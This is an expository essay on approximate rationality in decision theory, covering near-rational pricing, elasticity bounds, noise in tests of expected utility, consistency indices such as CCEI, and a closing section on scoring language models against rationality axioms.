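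The approximation guarantee has the same limitation. If u is the quadratic function above and v is within 0.005 of it, the option that maximises v can be any share from 20% to 40%. To bound the difference in behaviour, we need to know how sharply u curves as well as how close v is to it. A steeper peak narrows the range. With k = 100 and the same δ, the option that maximises v is within one percentage point of the option that maximises u.

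Flat maxima also help explain why people stop short of the best option. Someone who saves 25% of their income would gain only 0.0025 by finding the exact optimum, which may not justify an afternoon of calculation.

### Small losses with large effects

George Akerlof and Janet Yellen used this reasoning in 1985 to explain recessions and booms. Suppose a firm whose price is a fraction d too low loses 2d² of its profit, and a 5% rise in the money supply raises every firm's most profitable price by 5%. A firm that leaves its price unchanged loses only 0.5% of its profit. But if no firm changes its price, the extra money buys more goods, and output rises by about 5%. A 10% rise in the money supply would double the effect on output and quadruple each firm's loss, but only to 2%.

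The argument holds only if profit changes smoothly with the firm's own price. Under perfect competition, a seller who charges slightly more than everyone else loses all their customers, so a small mistake is expensive. Akerlof and Yellen therefore assumed that firms have some control over their prices. Under that assumption, small individual losses aren't evidence that the standard model's predictions about the whole economy are nearly right.

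Raj Chetty (2012) turned the problem around and asked what we can learn about people's preferences if they tolerate small losses. Economists measure the response to a price by its elasticity e, the percentage change in quantity for each 1% change in price. For a common type of utility function, buying a fraction d too much or too little costs the consumer about d²/(2e) of what they spend on the good. A consumer who tolerates a loss of τ can therefore be off by as much as √(2eτ). They may be off in one direction before the price changes and in the other afterwards, so for a change of P in the logarithm of the price, the observed elasticity can differ from the true one by up to

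2√(2eτ) / P.

Suppose the true elasticity is 0.5, consumers tolerate a loss of 1%, and the price rises by 65% (a change of 0.5 in its logarithm). Their purchases can then be up to about 10% away from the optimum both before and after the rise, and the observed elasticity can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. With the same tolerance and price rise, an observed elasticity of 0.1 is compatible with any true value from 0.02 to 0.5. If the price rises by only about 10%, the same observation is compatible with values from 0.001 to 8.2, so it provides almost no information about the true elasticity.

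Chetty applied his bounds to studies of how taxes affect work. In most of them, workers who ignored the tax change would have lost less than 1% of their earnings. He concluded that small frictions could explain why estimated responses are usually weaker in studies of individuals than in comparisons between countries. After allowing for frictions, he estimated an elasticity of 0.33 for the amount that employed people work. Frictions matter less for the decision whether to work at all, where ignoring a tax change tends to cost more.

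### Which part of the agent is rational?

Aronowitz raises a more basic problem in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, arguing that almost every theory of approximate rationality has a rival that fits all the same observations but divides the agent into different parts.

In her main example, you slightly prefer aubergine to Xi'an noodles until you notice that the restaurant also serves Lanzhou noodles, which you like less than Xi'an noodles. You then order the Xi'an noodles. Psychologists have often observed such reversals, which seem irrational because a dish you won't order shouldn't affect your ranking of the other two.

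In what Aronowitz calls the structural model, adapted from Andrew Howes and colleagues, you have a fixed and consistent ranking but can consult it only by taking noisy samples. The third dish helps because if Xi'an noodles are clearly better than some other dish, they are probably quite good. In her dispositional model, adapted from Thomas Icard, your preferences are your tendencies to produce such samples, and you need no stored ranking. Icard compares this to a Galton box, in which balls fall past rows of pegs and pile up in a bell curve, though nothing in the box represents the curve.

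Aronowitz gives both models the same equations, so they predict the same choices, but each describes a different way of being rational. In the structural model, your preferences are consistent and you do as well as your information allows, but you sometimes order a dish you don't prefer. In the dispositional model, your choices always reflect your preferences, but those preferences depend on the menu.

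She doubts that anything available to us can decide between the models. Ideal decision theory describes which choices a rational agent would make, not the mental processes behind them. Brain scans could make one model less plausible, but we have no agreed criterion for what would count as a stored preference. Simplicity favours a stored ranking when behaviour is very consistent and a tendency when it is very erratic, but it doesn't help with cases in between.

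The same ambiguity affects u and v. The mathematics doesn't depend on whether we treat v as what the person really wants and u as the result of noise, or u as the real preference and v as an economist's simplification.

One reply is that we often don't need to know whether u or v is the true preference. Whichever we choose, maximising the other loses at most 2δ, which matters little when δ is small. This reply doesn't help with the noodles, because if the ranking changes with the menu, there is no single u to compare with v.

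We could also deny that the two models conflict. Many economists treat a preference as a pattern in a person's choices, and both models give the same pattern. On this view, Aronowitz's argument doesn't undermine a theorem about choices, but it is still a problem for psychologists who want to explain how, and in what sense, people are rational.

Her point about simplicity suggests another answer. She thinks people fall somewhere between the extremes and that we may not know where. But someone with a very small ε is near the consistent end, where she finds the structural model more natural. Measuring ε could therefore make one reading more plausible as an account of some people, though it wouldn't prove it.

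The word "almost" in her conclusion is also a large qualification. She demonstrates the problem in detail for models based on sampling and extends it more loosely to memory and to preferences that change over time. She also notes that one reading is sometimes clearly better, even among sampling models. For instance, when scientists sample from a huge space of possible theories, it is implausible that they store the whole space in their heads.

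Aronowitz suggests looking for standards designed for imperfect agents, perhaps concerning efficiency, partial coherence or learning. Bounded optimality looks like a candidate, because it lets us judge a whole program by its results without labelling the parts. But to score those results we need a utility function. Ordering the wrong noodles counts as an error that a better program would avoid if we base that function on the stored ranking, but not if we base it on the tendency to sample.

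## What a guarantee adds to the evidence against the theory

Experimenters usually report how many people violate an axiom. An approximation guarantee could turn such a report into a limit on the theory's error. It might show, for example, that the expected utility of any lottery differs from its value to a particular person by at most five percentage points in the chance of the best prize. To establish such a limit, an experimenter has to find the person's points of indifference, calculate ε, allow for random answers and then apply the theorem.

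### Measuring ε

Chambers and Echenique point out that experimenters already use price lists to find points of indifference. In these lists, the comparison gamble's chance of the best prize rises from row to row. Shubatt and Yang call valuation tasks of this general kind a "workhorse" method.

Suppose the prizes are $4,000, $3,000 and nothing, and the chance of $4,000 rises by one percentage point per row. Someone switches to the gamble between 85% and 86% when the fixed option is a sure $3,000, and between 38% and 39% when it is a coin toss between $3,000 and nothing. Under exact reduction, the second switch would come between 42.5% and 43%. The violation is therefore between 3.5 and 5 percentage points, and ε is at least 0.035.

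These answers also give the gap between the person's utility u and the expected utility ℓ for the coin toss, because ℓ is the weighted average of the values of the sure prizes. So the theorem adds nothing about a lottery the experimenter has tested. It is useful for untested lotteries, but only if we have a value of ε that holds for every mixture. If 0.05 were such a value, the gap would be below 0.05 for every lottery over these three prizes.

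The payment method can distort the answers. Experimenters often pay for one row picked at random, which encourages honesty if people treat each row as a separate choice. But the random payment makes the whole list a compound lottery. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in 1987 that a standard method of this kind can fail to reveal the true valuations of people who violate independence, the people the experimenter wants to study.

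### Noise and missing lotteries

People often give different answers to the same question. This is a serious problem for estimating ε, because ε is the largest violation and random errors tend to raise a maximum. Suppose a person satisfies reduction exactly, but each equivalent chance they give has a random error with a standard deviation of five points. A test with a coin toss between two lotteries combines three such answers, so the measured violation has a standard deviation of 6.1 points. The largest measured violation is typically about 13 points after 20 separate tests and about 17 after 100, so running more tests makes the estimate worse.

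Repeating every price list 25 times and averaging the answers would lower the figure for 20 tests to 2.6 points, but this would require 1,500 price lists. Averaging also removes only errors that are as likely to be high as low. If people systematically undervalue lotteries that are hard to compare, repetition won't reveal it.

Untested lotteries cause the opposite error, since the largest violation may be among them. We can limit this error by assuming that a person's valuations don't change too abruptly. Suppose that moving a share m of the probability from some prizes to others changes u by at most 2m. The same move changes ℓ by at most m, so the gap for an untested lottery is at most 3m larger than the gap for a tested lottery that differs from it by such a move.

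With three prizes, an experimenter could test all 231 lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of 5%. Every other lottery is then within 3.3 points of a tested one, which adds at most 10 points to the bound. With ten prizes, there are 92,378 lotteries even if probabilities are restricted to multiples of 10%, and the allowance for untested lotteries rises to 75 points. The assumption is also questionable because, in the prospect-theory model that Chambers and Echenique use, the rate at which a lottery's value changes grows without limit as its main prize approaches certainty.

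Another way to fill the gaps is to fit a model to the tested lotteries and calculate ε from it, but the result is only as reliable as the model. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) measured two well-known violations of independence over a wide range of probabilities and prizes. They found regularities that no leading alternative to expected utility explains, so an ε calculated from one of those alternatives could be far from the true value.

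### When the guarantee is vacuous

Even a correct ε may be too large to give a useful bound. Chambers and Echenique's bound under relaxed independence is (d + 1)²ε for d + 1 prizes, so it reaches 1 and becomes vacuous when ε is 1/(d + 1)². The table compares this limit with those for relaxed reduction and for the tighter bounds from splitting lotteries evenly.

| Number of prizes | Independence, published bound | Independence, with splitting | Reduction, published bound | Reduction, with splitting |
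|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The guarantee stops being useful for predicting choices at half these values, because a prediction is safe only if the two options differ by more than twice the bound, and no two options can differ by more than 1.

The prospect-theory model satisfies reduction only if ε is at least 0.12. With ten prizes and an ε that large, the published bound rules nothing out, while the tighter bound limits the gap to 0.41 if no mixture violates reduction by more than 0.12. An experimenter who wants an informative guarantee should therefore use few prizes and test reduction instead of independence.

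### How much of the common ratio effect is noise?

The common ratio effect is evidence of a large ε only to the extent that it reflects preferences rather than random error. Suppose people have expected utility preferences but add a random error to each option's value. If they value a sure $3,000 above an 80% chance of $4,000 by D, dividing both chances by four shrinks the difference to D/4. The errors stay the same size, so more people choose against their preference. With normally distributed errors large enough that 80% of people take the sure $3,000, only 58% choose the 25% chance of $3,000 over the 20% chance of $4,000. This looks like a common ratio effect of 22 percentage points, though nobody's underlying preferences violate independence.

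Noise of this kind can bring the share down towards 50% but not below it. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment it fell to 35%.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking for valuations. For example, people can be asked what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of $30, and what amount, received with a 40% chance, is as good as a 32% chance of $30. Under expected utility, the two amounts are equal. In an online experiment with 900 participants, the researchers found no systematic difference of the kind the common ratio effect implies. When the same people chose between lotteries, noise could produce the effect even in those whose valuations showed no sign of it.

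Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that noise can bias valuations too. Suppose a person's utility for money is its square root, and each comparison has a random error of plus or minus 0.4 in utility. Without errors, both answers would be $19.20. In the first question, the error moves the square root of the answer by 0.4, and squaring the results gives an average of $19.36. In the second question, utility counts for only 40% as much, so the same error moves the square root by 1 and the average is $20.20. Comparing averages would suggest a common ratio effect even though the person maximises expected utility.

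In this example the bias favours finding the effect, so it can't explain why the experiment found none. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that expected utility is compatible with any pair of positive averages, depending on the noise and on how risk-averse people are. Counting how often one valuation exceeds the other avoids this problem, but the result then depends on how the errors in the two answers are correlated.

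They recommend a stricter test of choices, which requires the majority preference to reverse. If more than half of people prefer the sure amount, expected utility requires at least half to prefer the corresponding option after the chances shrink. This holds under many models of noise, including the one above. The same test works for present bias, since under exponential discounting, adding the same delay to both rewards doesn't change which is better.

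Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, collected 14,909 pairs of choices from 39 articles, covering 143 experimental designs. They compared the number of people who showed the effect with the number who showed its reverse, and counted a design only if the difference was statistically significant. The table shows their results and those of the majority test.

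| Experiments | Test | Common ratio effect | Reverse effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 designs | Significant difference between patterns | 59.4% | 10.5% |
| 143 designs | Majority changes sides | 41% | 7% |
| McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) | Majority changes sides | 10% | 10% |

Part of the difference between the last two rows comes from the choice of questions. Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied one version of prospect theory to 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. The model produced the common ratio effect in only 383 (10.5%), and in all of these the sure amount was within 20% of the risky option's average payment. Earlier experimenters mostly used questions of this kind, so they were likely to find the effect if it existed. McGranaghan and colleagues chose more varied questions, in which even someone who strongly distorts probabilities would seldom switch between the safer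 and the riskier option.

Blavatskyy and colleagues found that how the options are displayed also matters. In experiments by Leland and others, 87 of 137 people showed the effect when the chances in the second problem were one-twentieth of those in the first, but 41 did when the options appeared in a frequency format. When the chances were reduced by only a quarter, 24 people showed the effect without the frequency format and 3 with it. An approximate representation theorem assumes one ranking of lotteries, so if a new display changes the ranking, each display may need its own u and ε.

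The effect is common in the problems economists have traditionally used, and the simplest kind of noise doesn't explain all of it. But none of these percentages is an estimate of ε. Valuations are closer to what a guarantee requires, if researchers can agree on how to model the noise in them.

### Distances calculated from observed choices

Another approach measures how far a person's observed choices are from expected utility, without assuming anything about other lotteries. The index of Echenique and colleagues is the smallest adjustment to the standard model that would explain the choices.

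Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads costs $1, and one that pays $1 if it lands tails costs $1.20. Someone with $24.40 to spend buys 10 heads tickets and 12 tails tickets. For the same money they could have had 12 heads tickets, 10 tails tickets and 40 cents left over. Since the coin is fair, a risk-averse expected utility maximiser never buys more tails tickets than heads tickets at these prices. The CCEI, which measures consistency with any increasing utility function, is still 1, because inconsistency requires at least two purchases.

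We can explain the purchase by supposing that the person gives tails a probability of 54.5%, which is 1.2 times the probability of heads. We could also suppose that money is worth 1.2 times as much to them after tails, or that they thought the two tickets cost the same. Echenique and colleagues prove that these three kinds of adjustment are equivalent. The index e is 0.2 here, because the smallest adjustment that works changes the ratio between the two states by a factor of 1 + e = 1.2.

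This index also limits how much expected utility the person loses. Let V be the expected utility of a bundle, with the utility of no money set at 0, and let W be the same sum with an extra weight between 1 and 1 + e on each state. For every bundle, W is then between V and (1 + e)V. If the person buys the bundle x that maximises W, then for any other affordable bundle y,

V(x) ≥ W(x)/(1 + e) ≥ W(y)/(1 + e) ≥ V(y)/(1 + e).

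With e = 0.2, the person always gets at least 83% of the highest expected utility they could have afforded. So this index does bound the theory's error, but only for the purchases in the data.

Geoffroy de Clippel and Kareen Rozen independently developed a similar index, which measures how far a person's choices depart from the conditions for maximising utility. One such condition is that, when the person buys some of each good, the ratio of any two goods' marginal utilities equals the ratio of their prices. According to Echenique and colleagues, for risk-averse expected utility the index equals e/(1 + e), which is also the largest share of expected utility that the person can lose in the calculation above.

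The true loss can be much smaller. If the person had bought 10 heads tickets and 10.01 tails tickets, e would still be 0.2, even though moving a hundredth of a ticket would correct the mistake. The index depends on the price at which the person made the wrong trade-off, not on how much they bought.

In the three experiments that Echenique and colleagues analysed, each with more than 1,000 participants, closeness to expected utility varied widely even among people with a CCEI close to 1. Younger people, those with higher cognitive ability and those with jobs tended to be closer to expected utility. Measured closeness to expected utility also depended strongly on whether people bought less of an asset when its relative price rose, which expected utility with risk aversion requires and the CCEI largely does not capture.

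### How many people come close?

*Ever since Ellsberg* extends the comparison to unknown probabilities. It uses an experiment in which 154 people divided money among three securities, each paying out in a different state. The second state had a known probability of one-third, and the other two had unknown probabilities that added up to two-thirds.

This design can reveal aversion to ambiguity in ordinary purchases. Suppose someone buys more of the second security than of either of the others, even though the first is cheaper. If their beliefs are fixed, this makes sense only if they think the first state's probability is below one-third. If they do the same when the prices of the first and third securities are swapped, they must think the same of the third state. These beliefs can't both be right, since the two probabilities add up to two-thirds. Yet neither bundle was affordable when the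 person bought the other, so the choices are consistent with maximising some utility function. They are also consistent with maxmin preferences.

Only 20 of the 154 participants, or 13%, were exactly consistent with utility maximisation, and none were exactly consistent with expected utility. The table gives each theory's results on the study's version of the CCEI. All the theories treat the two unknown states alike.

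| Theory | Share of people scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 28.6% |
| A weighted average of the best and worst cases | 39.6% |
| Probabilistic sophistication (equal probabilities, but not necessarily expected utility) | 44.8% |
| Whichever of the previous two fits the person better | 50.0% |
| The broad class of theories with multiple priors | 68.2% |

Expected utility comes close to fitting some people's choices, but the wider theories can accommodate more patterns of choice. Using whichever of the two alternatives fits each person better raises the score by 0.038 on average. For over a quarter of participants the gain is more than 0.05, a large gain given that a perfect score is only 0.1 from the threshold in the table.

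When the experimenters told a different group that all three probabilities were one-third, the scores for utility maximisation and expected utility were very similar. Most people in that group scored only slightly lower for expected utility than for a much weaker theory, which requires only a consistent ranking in which a better chance of more money is always an improvement. Much of the misfit under known risk therefore comes from violations of requirements that expected utility shares with its main rivals.

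The approximate theorems about lotteries still require a complete and transitive ranking, but in the experiment with unknown probabilities, 134 of 154 people made choices that no such ranking can explain exactly if more money is always better. If these inconsistencies are noise, we have to remove them before applying a theorem, but if they are part of the person's preferences, we need a theorem that relaxes transitivity too.

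### Does the score belong to the person?

A guarantee based on one experiment would be more useful if it also described the person's behaviour elsewhere. One reason to doubt that it does is that Chen and colleagues found no correlation between people's scores on 22 experimental investment decisions and their scores on monthly supermarket purchases of meat and vegetables over two years.

They also found that each shopper's scores were only weakly correlated across different kinds of food, such as meat and snacks, and across different periods. The correlations rose when they tested for narrower types of utility function, so they may have been low partly because the general test is easy to pass. Purchases in the supermarket were also more random than choices in the experiment, and depended on things like the season, the time of day and promotions. Nitsch et al. (2022) likewise call their results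 on the reliability of current rationality measures a "sobering picture".

The level of detail in the data can matter more than the setting. Researchers usually combine purchases into monthly totals for a few kinds of food. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* instead tracks the daily purchases of 1,664 Danish households by barcode, and concludes that inconsistency costs them almost half their day-to-day budgets on average. In Kader's monthly supermarket data, the comparable figure was about 6% among households that violated GARP, though he used a different index.

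Neither figure is clearly right. Combining products assumes that people treat the items in each group as a unit, and averaging over a month can hide daily mistakes. But a household that buys the same jam at different prices on different days may be short of time or already have a full cupboard, and a test that ignores this will count the purchases as mistakes. The Danish study argues that its scores measure something real because households that report more stress or worry make more consistent purchases than others in similar circumstances.

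### How strict is the test?

A theory can fit well because it is accurate or because it excludes very little. This distinction matters more when an axiom is relaxed, because anyone satisfies relaxed reduction once ε is large enough.

In 1991 Reinhard Selten proposed measuring a theory's predictive success as the share of observed outcomes it predicts correctly minus the share of possible outcomes it allows. We can apply this measure to the coin toss between $3,000 and nothing. If a sure $3,000 has an equivalent chance of 85%, the coin toss could have any equivalent chance from 0 to 85%, and relaxed reduction allows a range of width 2ε around 42.5%. The table uses invented figures for how many people fall within each range.

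| ε | People within the range | Possible answers allowed | Predictive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | 12% | 0.48 |
| 0.12 | 90% | 28% | 0.62 |
| 0.30 | 100% | 71% | 0.29 |

Here the middle value of ε does best. Relaxing the axiom further includes the last 10% of people, but it also allows far more of the possible answers. This balance changes with more questions, because even a generous tolerance can be strict if the test is long enough. Someone who answered ten separate tests like this one at random would satisfy the axiom with ε = 0.12 on all ten about three times in a million.

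Drew Fudenberg and his co-authors measure a theory's completeness and its restrictiveness. Completeness is how much the theory improves on the predictions of a simple benchmark, as a share of the largest possible improvement. If the average error is 10 for the benchmark, 4 for the theory and 2 for the best possible prediction, the theory's completeness is 75%. Restrictiveness is how badly the theory fits artificial data that need not resemble real behaviour. A theory that fits such data perfectly has no restrictiveness, just as an axiom with a large enough ε excludes nothing.

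In the dispute about the common ratio effect, one test of expected utility allows each person to choose their less preferred option up to half the time, and most published results pass it. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated people who follow prospect theory, using a problem that produces the common ratio effect. The permissive test rejected expected utility in only 3 of 10,000 simulations, while the majority test rejected it in 9,727. Passing the permissive test is therefore only weak evidence for expected utility.

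### What the theorems are for

If every model fails a strict enough test, we need another reason to keep one. Dekel and Lipman (2009) think that refutation alone is a poor basis for choosing between models, because every useful model leaves something out. In *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, they argue that representation theorems are tools for prediction and understanding. A theorem links an intuitive idea, such as temptation, to a pattern of behaviour and a form of utility that economists can use.

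Dekel and Lipman give the example of an economist who explains why someone insures a house by assuming that the person dislikes risk, then uses this model to predict whether they will insure a car. The same person sometimes plays poker with friends, which contradicts the model. Dekel and Lipman wouldn't give up the model for that reason, because the person plays for the pleasure of the game, which has nothing to do with insurance.

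They go further and say that evidence against expected utility itself is no reason to abandon the model if it still predicts insurance well. But they would trust it more if someone could modify expected utility to escape refutation while making the same predictions about insurance. An approximation guarantee does part of this, because the person's own utility u fits the behaviour that refutes the standard model but ranks any two options that differ enough the same way the standard utility does.

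An economist who wants to predict insurance decisions may not need a bound over all lotteries, and could measure ε only for the losses and probabilities that matter in insurance. That guarantee would be easier to obtain and probably tighter, but it would not apply to other choices, such as bets in poker.

Dekel and Lipman also value the "story" behind a model, meaning its informal interpretation. They compare a model that has a story with a black box that predicts every choice perfectly. An economist using the box to design the best possible contract would have to try every contract in it, because the box doesn't explain why people choose as they do. By the same reasoning, a simple standard utility with a known error can be more useful than an exact but unstructured u. A guarantee gives the size of the error, but the economist still has to decide whether the standard story is a good one.

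### Scoring language models

Andrews proposes using representation theorems to evaluate and train language models. An evaluator would generate choice problems, collect a model's answers and calculate how far they are from satisfying the axioms. This requires neither known correct answers nor human feedback. Because the theorems give necessary and sufficient conditions, a model whose answers satisfy them has passed every test of that standard of rationality that those answers allow.

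Of the three penalties he suggests, the one for probabilities is the highest rate of sure loss, and the one for purchases is 1 minus the CCEI. The CCEI can overlook a violation of GARP only when another bundle costs exactly as much as the one bought. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random from continuous distributions makes such ties vanishingly unlikely, if the model always spends its whole budget and its choice in one problem doesn't depend on the prices in another.

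The third penalty tests whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can explain a model's investments. Suppose a model can buy one security that pays out if it rains and another that pays out if it stays dry. When the rain security costs 1 and the dry security costs 1.2, the model buys 10 rain securities and 12 dry ones. When the prices are swapped, it buys 12 rain securities and 10 dry ones. It buys more of the more expensive security both times, which no fixed belief can explain if the model is averse to risk.

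Andrews's relaxed axiom ignores a difference between two payoffs if shrinking the larger one to a fraction e of its value would remove it. In the example, the conflict disappears when e is at most 10/12, so the penalty is 1 − 10/12, or about 0.17. If the model had bought 10.1 instead of 12, the penalty would be only 0.01. Echenique and colleagues' index would be the same in both cases, because it depends only on which payoffs are larger. Andrews prefers a penalty that changes smoothly with the model's choices, which is more convenient for training.

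The penalties differ in what a small value guarantees. A small rate of sure loss means the probabilities are close to coherent ones, and a CCEI near 1 means the purchases are nearly the best available under some utility function. Andrews proves that the third penalty is zero exactly when expected utility with risk aversion explains the choices, and that a computer can calculate it efficiently. He doesn't derive a bound on how far the choices are from expected utility when the penalty is small but positive.

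An evaluator can ask a language model thousands of questions and repeat each one many times, so the 1,500 price lists that would exhaust a person are not an obstacle. But repeating a question doesn't remove the effect of its wording. Andrews recommends describing the same problem in several ways and counting any inconsistency between the answers as a violation. He would also assign the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each set of questions, because there is no clear reason why answers given in different roles should agree.

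Existing results vary with the test. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong, who found that GPT-3.5 had an average CCEI above 0.997 in each of four kinds of budget problem, higher than people score in similar experiments. Those problems had only two goods and relatively few budgets, so harder tests might find more violations. Tak and co-authors found in 2026 that language models often violate the axioms of expected utility, and that models that reason for longer violate them less. Paleka and co-authors found that models with more consistent forecasts tend to make more accurate ones. Andrews knows of no study that has applied the full joint test of beliefs and utility to a language model.

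He acknowledges that a model can satisfy every axiom while holding absurd beliefs or pursuing harmful goals, so he regards the penalties as a supplement to other evaluations and training signals. Evaluators also have to choose which axioms to apply. Expected utility penalises a model for being cautious when the probabilities are unknown, but some users may want that caution, and a weaker theory such as maxmin would allow it. The third test covers only choices whose results are amounts of money, so it can't yet assess a model that has to weigh several kinds of outcome in each state.
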